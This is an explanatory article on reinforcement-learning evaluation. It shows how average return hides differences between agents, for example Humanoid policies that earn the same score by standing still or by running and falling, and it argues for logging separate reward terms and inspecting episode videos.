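# How average return hides differences between reinforcement-learning agents, and what video inspection shows

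## What an average return measures, and what a video frame adds

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives an observation of its surroundings, called the environment, chooses an action, and gets back a reward, a number that scores how good or bad the current situation is. The state is a complete description of the environment at one moment, and the observation may cover only part of it. When the agent controls a simulated body, the observation is typically a list of joint angles and velocities, and the action is a set of torques at the joints.

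The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent picks an action from what it observes. One run of a policy, from a starting state until it fails or reaches the time limit, is an episode, also known as a rollout. The return is the sum of the rewards in that episode:

$$G = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $T$ is the number of steps in the episode. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field's key concepts, describes the goal of reinforcement learning as finding the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the episodes the policy could produce.

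Training involves chance because the network starts from random weights, the agent tries random actions, and the starting state varies. A seed is the number that fixes this randomness, so a different seed gives a different trained agent. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) therefore treats an algorithm's performance as a random variable and each training run as one draw from it.

### The simulated bodies

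Much of this research uses MuJoCo, a physics engine: a program that computes how jointed bodies move under forces and contacts. The documentation of OpenAI Gym, an early library of test environments, lists robotics, biomechanics, graphics and animation among its uses. DeepMind acquired MuJoCo in 2021 and set about making it open source, according to Farama, the organisation that maintains Gym's successor, Gymnasium. Brax is another engine, built for simulating rigid bodies at large scale, and it has its own versions of several of the same bodies. Each body has a simple task:

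- HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional runner, has to run.
- Hopper, which has one leg, has to hop.
- Walker2d, which has two legs, has to walk.
- Swimmer has to swim.
- Ant, which has four legs, has to run.
- Humanoid, with a torso, two legs and two arms, has to walk forward as fast as possible without falling over.
- HumanoidStandup, a humanoid as well, has to stand up.

Farama's environments add random noise to a fixed starting state, so every episode starts from a slightly different pose. The tasks are still used as standard tests, although Farama's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* describes two common training algorithms, TD3 and SAC, as able to solve even the most complex of them.

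### Four steps from a movement to a score

In a toy walking task, episodes last at most five steps, and at every step in which the agent is upright it receives a survival bonus of 2 plus its forward speed. Agent A stands still and collects 2, 2, 2, 2, 2. Agent B runs at speed 3 and collects 5, 5 before it falls, which ends the episode. Both have a return of 10. Getting from these movements to a published score takes four steps of adding or averaging, and each step discards information.

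The environment first adds several reward terms into one number. Agent B's 5 is a bonus of 2 plus a speed of 3, but the same bonus with a speed of 4 and an effort penalty of 1 would also give 5, and nobody could tell the two apart from the reward alone. Real rewards have this form. Farama's documentation for *Humanoid*, for example, defines the reward as a bonus for staying up plus a reward for forward speed, minus penalties for large actions and hard contacts. Gymnasium also returns the individual terms at every step in a record named "info", so a researcher who saves that record can recover them.

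The next step, summing rewards over time, discards the order of events, the length of the episode and the fall. Episode length would distinguish A, which lasts five steps, from B, which lasts two, but not two equally long episodes with rewards of 2, 2, 6 and 6, 2, 2. In the first of these, the body gathers speed, while in the second it lurches forward and then stalls.

Researchers then average over episodes. Suppose agent C stands still in half of its episodes and runs and falls in the other half. Its average is 10, the same as A's and B's, and doesn't show that C does two different things. Returns usually vary between episodes too. Farama's tutorial *Recording Agents* lists four episodes of a pole-balancing task with returns of 23, 15, 200 and 67. The average is 76.25, which doesn't show that one episode reached 200 and another only 15.

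Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, give an everyday example. One breakfast-cooking robot makes the best breakfast ever on 85% of mornings and burns all the eggs on the rest; another makes a somewhat worse breakfast every day. Their expected returns can be equal, though most people would prefer the second robot. In experiments on Brax's Ant, with noise added to the actions, policies trained with SAC scored about 6,750, and their returns typically deviated from the median by 119 points. Policies the researchers trained for consistency scored about 4,790, with a typical deviation of less than one point. Flageat and colleagues therefore propose subtracting a user-chosen multiple of the spread from the average. This penalty favours the consistent robot, but it doesn't affect agent C, whose returns are all exactly 10 and so have no spread. For such cases they add a separate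 behavioural measure, computed for legged robots from how much of the episode each foot spends on the ground.

The last average is taken over training runs. If ten runs of an algorithm produce five agents like A and five like B, the mean is still 10, as it would be for ten agents like A. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) show how unrepresentative such a mean can be. They trained 1,000 agents with DQN, a standard algorithm, on Mountain Car, a small driving task. The mean return was about −425, but the most likely result for any single agent was about −450, and some agents reached −250.

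An average return can also combine runs that move differently. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared three training runs of one algorithm on cheetah_run, a running task from DeepMind's control suite on which the algorithm performs well. They started all three policies from the same state and drew the first 25 steps. One policy began with a small hop, another walked at first, and the third made a medium hop and then a larger jump.

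*Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) reports returns averaged over the last five evaluations of each training run and then over ten seeds. On Hopper, the new method scores 2,944 and TD3 scores 2,897, each with a margin of more than 450, so the two are tied by this measure. Each number summarizes fifty evaluations but doesn't show whether the bodies hop in the same way.

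Ranking methods by return can give a different order from ranking them by how they act. *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (2026) compared training variants on two tasks, a simulated leg and a standing dog, and looked at how far each policy kept its actions from the limits of the allowed range. The variants ranked in the same order on both tasks by this distance, but not by return. Someone who picked the variant with the best return on each task would therefore have drawn opposite conclusions about whether keeping actions away from the limits goes with success.

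### Why researchers report the average all the same

There are good reasons for the habit. If the goal is by definition the highest expected return, then the average over episodes is simply an estimate of how far the agent has got. (The match is a little loose in practice. As Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, points out, most algorithms train on a discounted return, in which later rewards count for less, while papers report the undiscounted sum. That makes algorithms with different discounts comparable, at the price of scoring them on something they did not optimise.)

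The average is also easy to compute, because the simulator already produces the rewards and they only have to be added up. Nobody has to judge the behavior, so two laboratories with the same policy and the same environment will get about the same number without first agreeing on what a good walk looks like. Researchers do use other scores for tasks with a clear end. *Revisiting Mixture Policies in Entropy-Regularized Actor-Critic* (2026) covers 57 environments and reports success rates for 40 of them. It reports average return for the other 17, which are MuJoCo and DeepMind control tasks, because a task such as running has no obvious point at which it counts as a success.

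Finally, an average comes with a theory of its own uncertainty. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) gives the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval:

$$\mu \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean over $n$ training runs and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. The factor 1.96 is too small when there are few runs; Patterson and colleagues give 4.303 for three runs and 2.262 for ten.

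Researchers need such intervals because small samples of runs can be misleading. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah with identical settings and split the runs into two groups of five. A significance test showed a difference between the groups (p = 0.0016), though only the seeds differed. Small samples can also miss rare failures. On a task where about 5% of DQN runs fail badly, Patterson and colleagues calculate a roughly 60% chance that ten runs will include no such failures. *Position* (2024) concludes that trustworthy intervals need at least 100 seeds for each algorithm and environment, and that running enough seeds takes at least 20 to 50 times more computing.

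More seeds can fix an imprecise average, but the toy walkers' average is already exact. Every episode returns exactly 10, so the standard deviation is zero and the confidence interval has no width. A thousand more runs would not change that, and half of the agents would still fall over. In general, quadrupling the number of runs halves the interval but does not reduce the variety among the agents. Something similar happens in real comparisons. In *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), SAC and TD3 reach average returns of 1,000 and 998 on a MuJoCo task, and neither of two statistical tests finds a difference between them, which is the correct result for returns. The paper also lists jitter, smoothness and stability as properties of a policy that could be measured and compared.

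### Strips, videos and clips

The last frame of each toy episode would distinguish the two agents, because A is upright and B has fallen. Images recover much of what the sum over time removed, namely posture, the order of events, and how the episode ended. They are less useful for separating the reward terms that were added together. A viewer can see speed and a fall but not torques or contact forces, so the saved reward terms are the better record of those. A video of one episode also doesn't show what happens in the agent's other episodes or in agents trained with other seeds.

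Practitioners still recommend watching video of agents. In *Spinning Up as a Deep RL Researcher*, Achiam (2018) advises newcomers to log every statistic they can and occasionally watch videos of the agent for insights they would not get otherwise. According to Farama's recording tutorial, ten seconds of video sometimes reveal what people miss in hours of staring at reward plots. Both recommendations are based on experience, not on a count of how often video changes a conclusion. Henderson and colleagues want papers to show the learned policy in action alongside its returns.

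Researchers do this in three forms. One is the frame strip, a row of still images from one episode in time order, like the 25-step pictures that Hussing and colleagues used. It fits on a printed page and lets a reader compare several agents side by side. But it omits the movement between images, so if they happen to fall once per stride, they will all show the same pose. A reader also cannot judge speed without knowing the time between frames.

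The full video has no such gaps. Gymnasium's recording tool saves each episode from first step to last in its own file, and a viewer can go through it frame by frame. Watching every episode takes a long time, however. A Humanoid episode of 1,000 steps at 0.015 seconds each lasts 15 seconds. Flageat and colleagues put the common number of evaluation episodes at around 200, which comes to 50 minutes of video for one agent and more than eight hours for ten seeds. Training would produce far more video, so the tutorial's example records only every 250th episode out of 10,000.

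A selected clip is an excerpt or a single episode that a person or a rule has picked out. Farama suggests triggers that start a recording when an episode looks interesting, which is a sensible way to find failures. But the clip doesn't show how common its contents are. A fall that happens in one episode out of 200 looks the same as a fall that happens in half of all episodes, and a researcher who wants to show a good gait can usually find an episode that has it. To use a clip as evidence about a policy, a reader has to know who or what chose it and from how many episodes.

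## Humanoid: how standing still earns as much as running

The two toy walkers had equal returns because a survival bonus made up for a lack of speed. The same can happen in Humanoid. The reward formula alone shows that an agent that never takes a step can earn as much as one that runs at 4 metres per second and falls halfway through the episode.

### The reward for one step

In Humanoid-v5, the current version, the reward at step $t$ is

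$$r_t = 5h_t + 1.25v_t - 0.1\lVert a_t\rVert^2 - c_t$$

The first term is the survival bonus, which Farama calls healthy_reward. The factor $h_t$ depends only on the height of the torso's centre. It is 1 while the centre is between 1.0 and 2.0 metres above the ground, and 0 otherwise. The torso starts at about 1.4 metres, so it can sink by about 0.4 metres and the agent still receives the full bonus of 5.

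The second term rewards forward speed. The environment calculates $v_t$ by dividing the distance the centre of mass has moved forward since the last step by the 0.015 seconds between steps. Moving backwards makes this term negative.

The last two terms are penalties. The control cost depends on $a_t$, the torques at the 17 joints, each between −0.4 and 0.4. Even with every joint at its limit, the control cost is only 0.1 × 17 × 0.16 = 0.272 per step. The contact cost $c_t$ is a very small multiple of the squared contact forces, capped at 10. An episode ends when the torso leaves the permitted height range, or after 1,000 steps (15 seconds).

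Scores from older versions of the task are not quite comparable. In Humanoid-v4, one bug kept the contact cost at 0, and another gave the survival bonus on every step, even when the body was unhealthy. Version 5 restores the contact cost and limits the bonus to healthy steps. The bonus bug matters little under the default settings, because the episode stops at the first unhealthy step, so the bug adds at most 5 to the score. Farama also warns against comparing training results from before and after release 0.21 of the Gym library, which slightly changed the robot. The bonus of 5 per step, however, has been part of the task since the first version.

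### Four agents with a return of 5,000

Suppose that the penalties are zero and that each agent moves at a constant speed from the first step.

| Agent | Speed | Steps | Reward per step | Return | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0 m/s | 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 0 m |
| Walks, then falls | 1 m/s | 800 | 6.25 | 5,000 | 12 m |
| Runs, then falls | 4 m/s | 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 30 m |
| Inconsistent, good episode | 2.4 m/s | 1,000 | 8 | 8,000 | 36 m |
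| Inconsistent, bad episode | 2.4 m/s | 250 | 8 | 2,000 | 9 m |

The inconsistent agent finishes half of its episodes and falls early in the other half, so its average return is also 5,000, and its average distance is 22.5 metres. A standard deviation over episodes would identify this agent, since each of its returns is 3,000 from the mean, but as with the toy walkers, it would not distinguish the other three from one another.

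A short formula covers all of these cases. If an agent stays up for $T$ steps and ends $d$ metres ahead of where it started, its forward rewards add up to $1.25d/0.015$, whatever its speed was along the way. Without penalties, the return is therefore

$$G = 5T + 83.3d$$

The return $G$ alone does not determine both the distance $d$ an agent covers, in metres, and the number of steps $T$ it stays up. A metre of progress earns 83.3 points, about the same as staying up for 17 steps, or a quarter of a second. Standing for the whole episode earns as much as 60 metres of progress. Any agent with $d = 60 - 0.06T$ therefore has a return of 5,000, and the table shows three points on that line.

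The control cost hardly changes this. Even if an agent stood still with every joint at its torque limit, it would lose 272 points over the episode and keep 4,728, before any contact cost. Standing normally takes far less torque, so the loss would usually be smaller.

### Policies that stood still

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) encountered the problem with trained agents in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*. Their method, Augmented Random Search (ARS), uses simple policies in which each torque is a weighted sum of the observations. ARS makes small random changes to the weights, runs an episode with each change and one with its opposite, and moves the weights in the directions that scored higher. On the tasks with a survival bonus, it found policies that stood still for a thousand steps.

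Mania and colleagues describe these policies as likely local optima, meaning that every small change makes the return worse even though much better policies exist. For example, a Humanoid agent might earn 5,000 by standing still. If a small change to its weights makes it walk clumsily at 1 m/s and fall after 100 steps, it earns 625, so the search rejects the change. At that speed, the agent would have to stay up for more than 800 steps to earn more than it does by standing still.

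Without the bonus, the order is reversed, with standing earning 0 and the clumsy walk earning 125. Mania and colleagues therefore subtracted the bonus during training and kept the default reward for testing. Falling still reduces the return, because it ends the episode and prevents any further forward reward. Using ARS, they then found Humanoid policies that averaged more than 11,500 points under the default reward.

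Mania and colleagues also objected to the common practice of measuring progress by how many episodes an algorithm needed to reach a threshold return. Two earlier papers had set the Humanoid threshold at 2,500 and 5,280, and they did not consider either number meaningful for locomotion. With the v5 weights, an agent can reach 2,500 by standing for 500 steps and then collapsing. It can reach 5,280 by standing for the whole episode while drifting forward 3.4 metres. An agent that stands until the last few steps and then topples forward scores slightly above 5,000.

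They used a threshold of 6,000 instead, which an agent can reach only by moving at least 12 metres. An agent that runs at 4 m/s and falls at step 600 still reaches 6,000, so the threshold doesn't rule out falling.

### The case for keeping the bonus

In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) tested the effect of dropping the survival bonus, which can trap an agent in a standing position. They trained a two-legged walker in PyBullet, another physics simulator, using TD3 with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5. They repeated each experiment ten times and scored all the policies without the bonus, so that standing still could not inflate the result.

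The default bonus of 1 did much better than the other two. With no bonus, the agents struggled to discover a basic walk and tended to fall forward. With a bonus of 5, the walker learned to balance but never stepped forward. Whether a bonus helps or hurts depends on its size relative to the reward for speed, so a size that works for one body may not work for another.

This seems to conflict with the ARS result, where removing the bonus helped. Mania and colleagues suggest a possible explanation. They think the designers probably included the bonus to help policies that act partly at random, because random actions keep the body moving anyway. ARS policies have no such randomness, so they can hold a pose for a thousand steps. In the walker experiment, TD3 added random noise to its actions during training, which fits this account, although neither paper tested it directly.

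Whether an agent gets stuck standing still also depends on how it controls its joints. Reda and colleagues also trained policies that choose target angles for the joints, with a separate controller working out the torques. These policies got stuck more easily, because one constant set of target angles is enough to keep the agent standing and collecting the bonus. The problem was worst for the two-legged walker. To remedy this, they started training from a wider range of poses and returned to the normal starting pose once the agent had a basic gait.

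A bonus can also keep an agent from moving too fast. *ALLSTEPS* (2020) trained a humanoid to cross stepping stones and found that it tended to move unnaturally fast to collect the reward for progress. Partly to discourage this, the reward included a bonus of 2 for each step in which the base of the body stayed at least 0.7 metres above the lower foot.

Other humanoid tasks calculate reward differently. *GPU-Accelerated Robotic Simulation for Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compares the reward weights of several humanoid running tasks and lists a bonus of 2, rather than Humanoid's 5, both for Roboschool, another collection of simulated robots, and for its own version. DeepMind's control suite multiplies running speed by one factor for how upright the body is and another for how gentle its actions are. Because these terms are multiplied rather than added, good balance cannot make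 up for a lack of speed.

### Humanoid scores in 2026

Published Humanoid scores often fall close to 5,000, where the return is least informative. *GeMPO* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method for diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. An earlier version of the paper called the method SiMPO and compared four variants of it with six other algorithms on Humanoid-v4. The scores below are average returns after a million training steps, with standard deviations over five seeds. The last column is calculated from the formula above. An agent can earn at most 5,000 from the bonus, so anything beyond that has to come from forward movement.

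| Method | Average return | Least average distance |
|---|---|---|
| SiMPO-Lin. Neg. | 5,466 ± 377 | 5.6 m |
| SiMPO-Linear | 5,376 ± 154 | 4.5 m |
| SAC | 5,298 ± 69 | 3.6 m |
| TD3 | 5,263 ± 47 | 3.2 m |
| DIPO | 5,184 ± 132 | 2.2 m |
| SiMPO-Exp | 5,100 ± 238 | 1.2 m |
| SiMPO-Square | 5,068 ± 435 | 0.8 m |
| DACER | 3,142 ± 2,557 | none |
| QSM | 2,308 ± 468 | none |
| QVPO | 1,375 ± 886 | none |

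Seven of the ten methods score between about 5,100 and 5,500. Standing still in every episode could not bring the average above 5,000, so their agents must sometimes move, but the scores do not show that they walk. An agent could earn SAC's 5,298 by staying up for all 15 seconds and creeping forward 3.6 metres, or by running 32 metres at 4 m/s and falling at step 530.

The small standard deviations for TD3 and SAC may be a sign that the agents creep forward. If every agent survives to the end of the episode, each gets exactly 5,000 from the bonus, and only the small reward for moving forward can differ between seeds. This is a guess from the numbers, and a record of episode lengths would settle it.

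The ranking is hard to interpret for the same reason. SiMPO-Lin. Neg. is 168 points ahead of SAC, which equals the reward for two metres of progress or 34 steps of staying up. A reader cannot tell whether the better method produced faster agents, steadier ones, or agents that gave up some speed for steadiness or the reverse.

Other 2026 results are well clear of this range. *NASDAQ* (2026) reports averages over five seeds on Humanoid-v5, also after a million steps. Its own method reaches 9,938, and two others, MR.Q and OFENet+TD3, reach 7,207 and 6,063. An average of 9,938 requires at least 59 metres of progress per episode, or about 4 m/s if the agent stays up throughout, so these agents certainly run. TD7 scores 4,400, DreamerV3 2,568 and TD-MPC2 383, and for these three the return sets no minimum distance at all. (A million steps is a small budget, equal to 1,000 full episodes. ARS needed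 142,600 episodes on average to reach 6,000.)

Standing still looks even better once researchers combine scores from several tasks. To do that, they usually rescale each score so that a random policy gets 0 and some reference algorithm gets 1:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{random}}{\text{reference} - \text{random}}$$

*ProDVI* (2026) lists these returns for Humanoid-v5: 92.2 for a random policy (roughly 18 steps of staying up), 2,897 for an enlarged version of TD3, and 4,958 for an enlarged version of SAC. With TD3 as the reference, an agent that stood still and earned 5,000 would get a normalised score of 1.75 and appear 75% better than TD3. With SAC as the reference, it would get 1.01. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) uses 7,000 as its upper bound for Humanoid, and dividing by that would give standing still a score of 0.71.

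Rewarding agents for standing still can change an overall ranking. The reference values in *ProDVI* closely reproduce the five-task averages that *NASDAQ* reports, including 0.36 for TD-MPC2 and 0.66 for DreamerV3. If TD-MPC2's Humanoid agents had only stood still, TD-MPC2's average would have risen to 0.69, overtaking DreamerV3's, even though the agents walked no better.

### Logging the terms separately

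Nobody needs a video to find out whether a Humanoid agent is standing still. Gymnasium's "info" record lists the survival bonus as reward_survive and the forward reward as reward_forward, along with the body's position. Adding up each entry over an episode splits the 5,000 points as follows:

| Agent | Survival bonus | Forward reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 5,000 | 0 |
| Walks, then falls | 4,000 | 1,000 |
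| Runs, then falls | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Inconsistent, average | 3,125 | 1,875 |

The first three agents are now easy to tell apart, but the inconsistent agent has the same averages as an agent that runs at 2.4 m/s and falls at step 625 every time. Researchers would have to save the totals for each episode, or at least the episode lengths, to see that the inconsistent agent finishes half of its runs.

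This takes almost no extra work and covers every episode. A simpler alternative is to score the policies without the bonus, as Reda and colleagues did. A standing agent then scores roughly zero, but the result is still a single number that mixes speed with survival.

*LPPG-RL* (2025) also keeps the reward terms separate during training. It treats Humanoid as three objectives in order of priority: survive, move forward, and save energy. An agent that stands still meets the first objective perfectly and fails the second. The order also reflects the main argument for the survival bonus, that a body has to learn to stay up before it can learn to walk.

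### Gaits that the reward terms cannot separate

Separate reward terms show how far the body went and how long it stayed up, but very little about how it moved. A humanoid that hops on one leg would get the same bonus and forward reward as one that walks at the same speed, and their returns would differ only by the small penalties. A researcher needs images or a behavioural measure to tell them apart.

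Mania and colleagues saw such gaits when they trained ARS on Humanoid with 100 different seeds. Some bodies hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirling motion. Those walking backwards were presumably facing backwards while moving forwards, since the forward term penalises backward travel. The researchers took these results as another reason to test algorithms on many seeds.

Mania and colleagues do not report the return for each gait, so these gaits do not establish that equal scores can hide different movements. The odd gaits came from the seeds on which training was slower, and the hopping humanoid may have scored less than the walking ones. In that case, the average return would have reflected the difference.

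Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) come closer to that claim in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*. They trained a humanoid with 21 powered joints to cross courses with gaps, hurdles and walls. The reward was mainly for forward speed, with a constant bonus for not falling. Humanoid agents trained with identical settings but different seeds moved in very different ways, and they varied much more than agents with the study's two-legged walker or four-legged body. Some of the differences were associated with differences in learning speed and final performance, which suggested that the weaker agents were stuck in local optima. Heess and colleagues interpreted the others as alternative solutions to the same task.

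An average return would hide that second group. However, Heess and colleagues describe the group in only one sentence, and they don't give the returns of any two agents or count how many fell into each group. They attribute the variety to the humanoid's many joints, which let it satisfy the same reward in many ways, some of them "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory".

The height rule limits which of these strategies researchers see. In the default Humanoid task, an episode ends as soon as the torso drops below 1 metre, so a crawling gait can't earn anything. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Batra and colleagues removed such a rule and used an algorithm that searches for varied gaits, sorted by the share of time each foot spends on the ground. That range includes gaits in which the feet never touch the ground, and the search found a humanoid that moved without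 using its feet.

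## HumanoidStandup: equal scores, one agent sitting and one fallen

In HumanoidStandup, a body built like the one in Humanoid starts out lying on the ground, and the agent has to make it stand up and keep it standing. No height rule ends the episode early, so every episode lasts the full 1,000 steps, even if the agent falls over. *Continuous Neural Algorithmic Planners* (He, Veličković and colleagues, 2022) compared two kinds of agent on this task and found no apparent difference in their average returns. But in frames from one episode of each, one agent was sitting and the other had fallen back to the ground.

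### The experiment and the frames

The baseline agent was trained with PPO, a standard algorithm. The new method, CNAP, adds a planning step. It predicts where a small sample of possible actions would lead and passes the predictions to a second network, which He and colleagues had already trained to imitate value iteration, a classical planning algorithm. The policy then chooses its action from both the observation and this network's output.

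CNAP has four variants, which differ in how they sample possible actions. The researchers trained all four and the baseline for a million steps on Humanoid and on HumanoidStandup, where a million steps is only 1,000 episodes, and plotted the average return during training. For two simpler tasks, Swimmer and HalfCheetah, they averaged over 100 episodes and combined five seeds in each curve. After training, they recorded one episode of the baseline and one of the CNAP variant Manual-Gaussian, which samples actions from a fixed bell curve. They printed frames from each episode at equal time intervals.

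| Task | Average return | PPO agent in the frames | CNAP agent in the frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | CNAP higher | Swam more slowly | Folded its body slightly faster and swam more quickly |
| HalfCheetah | CNAP higher | Soon fell over and never righted itself | Kept its balance and ran forward |
| Humanoid | CNAP higher | Stayed in place and soon lost its balance | Walked forward in small steps |
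| HumanoidStandup | No apparent difference | Lost its balance and fell back to the ground | Stayed sitting and tried to get up |

On the first three tasks, the frames match the scores and help explain them. For example, a HalfCheetah that has fallen over will collect less reward for running. HumanoidStandup is the only task where the frames point to a difference that doesn't appear in the scores.

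He and colleagues infer from this difference that CNAP's solution "appears to be more robust". In their appendix, they conclude only that CNAP did better "in this example". The frames support this narrower conclusion, but the claim about robustness concerns what CNAP agents usually do, so it needs evidence from more than one episode.

The appendix also attributes the similar scores to both agents' failure to stand up. This is a weak explanation because the task rewards more than standing.

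### What the task pays for height

Leaving out two penalties, the reward at step $t$ is

$$r_t = \frac{z_t}{\tau} + 1$$

where $z_t$ is the height of the torso's centre above the ground and $\tau$ is a fixed length of time. The agent is paid for how high its torso is, not for how far the torso has risen since the last step. A sitting agent therefore earns more than a lying one at every single step, even if it never gets any closer to standing.

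The documentation is inconsistent about $\tau$. According to Gym's *Humanoid Standup*, which describes the older versions, $\tau$ is the length of one simulation frame. The designers divided by one frame instead of the five in a step to inflate the rewards a little and speed up learning. In Gymnasium's *Humanoid Standup*, which describes the current version, $\tau$ is the length of the whole step, given as 0.05 seconds, or five frames of 0.01 seconds. That page also describes the default reward settings as effectively unchanged, so the two pages can't both be right.

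The older page is probably the better guide. He and colleagues used version 2 of Swimmer and HalfCheetah, and if they also used version 2 of HumanoidStandup, the older page covers it. The newer page also has at least one other oddity, since it gives a starting height of 1.4 metres for a body that is supposed to be lying down.

Farama defines the length of a step as the number of frames times the length of one frame. Humanoid's step lasts 0.015 seconds and contains five frames, so each frame lasts 0.003 seconds. HumanoidStandup may well use the same frame length.

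The comparison between sitting and lying hardly depends on the value of $\tau$. The table below shows the return for holding the torso at one height for a whole episode, under each of the three possible values. The lying height is the starting height in Gym's documentation, and the sitting height is a rough assumption.

| Posture | Torso height | Return, τ = 0.003 s | Return, τ = 0.01 s | Return, τ = 0.05 s |
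|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 0.105 m | 36,000 | 11,500 | 3,100 |
| Sitting | 0.45 m | 151,000 | 46,000 | 10,000 |

The sitting agent earns three to four times as much as the fallen one in every column. The calculations below use 0.003 seconds, which gives a difference of 115,000 points.

The penalties can't close a gap of that size. The control cost and the cap on the contact penalty are the same as in Humanoid, so an agent can lose at most 272 points per episode to the control cost and 10,000 to the contact penalty. Losing the full 10,000 would take something like a single force of 4,500 newtons at every step.

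Since every episode has the same length, the return without penalties depends only on the torso's average height $\bar z$:

$$G = 1000\left(1 + \frac{\bar z}{\tau}\right)$$

Two agents can therefore have the same return and still move differently. An agent that holds its torso at 1 metre for 385 steps and then lies flat for the remaining 615 scores about the same as one that sits for the whole episode. This can't be what happened in the CNAP experiment, because neither filmed agent got up.

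The appendix's explanation would work for a different reward. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018) also has a task in which a humanoid starts on its back and has to get up, and it uses two versions of the reward. The sparse version gives a reward of 1 when the torso is above 1.1 metres and 0 otherwise, so sitting is rewarded no more than lying down. The other version also rewards height below 1.1 metres, so an agent has to give up the immediate reward for sitting to get the later reward for standing. HumanoidStandup's reward resembles this second version, and agents that learn to sit but get no further may be stuck for the same reason.

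### How the scores could still have matched

If the filmed PPO agent lay on the ground for most of its episode, it should have scored far less than the CNAP agent. Three explanations could reconcile this with the agents' similar average returns.

The filmed episode may have been unrepresentative. The PPO agent may usually stay sitting, or the CNAP agent may usually fall. He and colleagues write that all the methods learned to sit up, which suggests that the PPO agent ending up on its back was an exception. The filmed agents could also be untypical of their methods. On a version of Mountain Car, one type of CNAP agent averaged a score of 63 with a spread of 38, so a single agent or episode may be a poor guide to the average.

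The torsos may also have been closer in height than "sitting" and "fallen" suggest. The CNAP agent may have slumped, and the PPO agent may have propped itself up on its arms. Each centimetre of average height adds about 3,300 points per episode. A 2-centimetre difference would add 6,700 points, about 4% of the sitting agent's return, and could easily go unnoticed in a noisy learning curve, though a 10-centimetre difference would be much harder to miss.

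Finally, the PPO agent may have fallen late. If it sat until step $T$ and then lay flat, its return would be

$$G = 36{,}000 + 115\,T$$

An agent that falls at step 900 gets a return of 139,500, only 8% less than one that sits throughout. If it falls at step 100, it gets 47,500, less than a third of the sitting agent's return. According to the paper's main text, the PPO agent "fell quickly", which suggests that it didn't fall late, unless "quickly" describes the speed of the fall itself.

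If the PPO agent regularly falls near the end of an episode, the two agents behave differently, and the average return makes that difference look small. If the frames came from an unrepresentative episode, both agents may usually sit, and the average may have hidden nothing.

The returns of the two filmed episodes would help to decide, but He and colleagues do not report them. The PPO agent's average is near 150,000, so a return near 50,000 would mean the episode was unusual, while one near 140,000 would fit a late fall. The torso's height over time would help more, because it would show when the agent fell and how high it was sitting before. In version 5, Gymnasium saves this at every step in the "info" record, as the torso's vertical distance from its starting position.

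### How many episodes a claim needs

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often an agent stays sitting until the end of an episode. If it does so in all $n$ of $n$ recorded episodes, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from $p$ to 100%, where

$$p^n = 0.025$$

This $p$ is the rate at which a perfect record would still turn up 2.5% of the time by luck.

| Record | 95% interval for the true rate |
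|---|---|
| 1 out of 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
| 5 out of 5 | 48% to 100% |
| 10 out of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 20 out of 20 | 83% to 100% |
| 100 out of 100 | 96% to 100% |

We can learn very little from one episode per agent about how often each agent stays sitting. The confidence interval for that rate is 2.5% to 100% for the CNAP agent, which stayed sitting, and 0% to 97.5% for the PPO agent, which fell. If both agents stayed sitting in half of their episodes, one recording of each would still show CNAP sitting and PPO fallen a quarter of the time.

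Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two rates from small samples, gives a similar result. It calculates how often randomly assigning the episodes to the two agents would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one. With one episode each, a sitting agent and a fallen one give a p-value of 1, the weakest possible result, because every assignment produces a split that uneven. With three episodes each, all sitting for one agent and all fallen for the other, the p-value is 0.10. The same complete split falls below the usual threshold of 0.05 only with at least four episodes each.

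Real differences are rarely that clear. If one agent stays up in 90% of episodes and the other in 60%, a researcher needs about 32 episodes of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 15 seconds per episode, watching all 16 minutes of video is tedious but feasible. A program that checks the final torso height could count the falls instead.

Running more episodes of the same two agents would still not show whether CNAP as a method is more robust, because another seed might have produced a PPO agent that stays sitting. A test of the method should treat each trained agent, rather than each episode, as one observation. If all five of five CNAP agents usually stayed sitting and all five of five PPO agents usually fell, the p-value would be 0.008. If the HumanoidStandup curves also combine five seeds, He and colleagues had already trained enough agents to run this test.

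Staying up in an undisturbed episode is some evidence that an agent is robust, but "robust" usually means that the agent keeps working when conditions change, which researchers can test directly.

*Multi-Horizon Future Discovery for Physics-Informed Exploration* (2026) tests a new training method, HTC², and several older ones. The researchers took agents trained under normal physics and, without retraining them, increased gravity, friction, mass or damping. They then measured what share of its normal return each agent kept.

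On a task in which a one-legged body has to stand, agents trained with two of the older methods, RIDE and E3B, had nearly the same average return under normal physics, 871 and 858. With gravity 1.5 times as strong, the RIDE agents kept 52% of their return and the E3B agents kept 4%. These are averages over only four seeds, and the RIDE figure has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, but the gap is still large. HTC² had the highest return under normal physics, 884, and kept 30% of it under stronger gravity. The returns under stronger gravity showed, without any video, a difference in robustness that the similar returns under normal physics had hidden.

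### What happens between two frames

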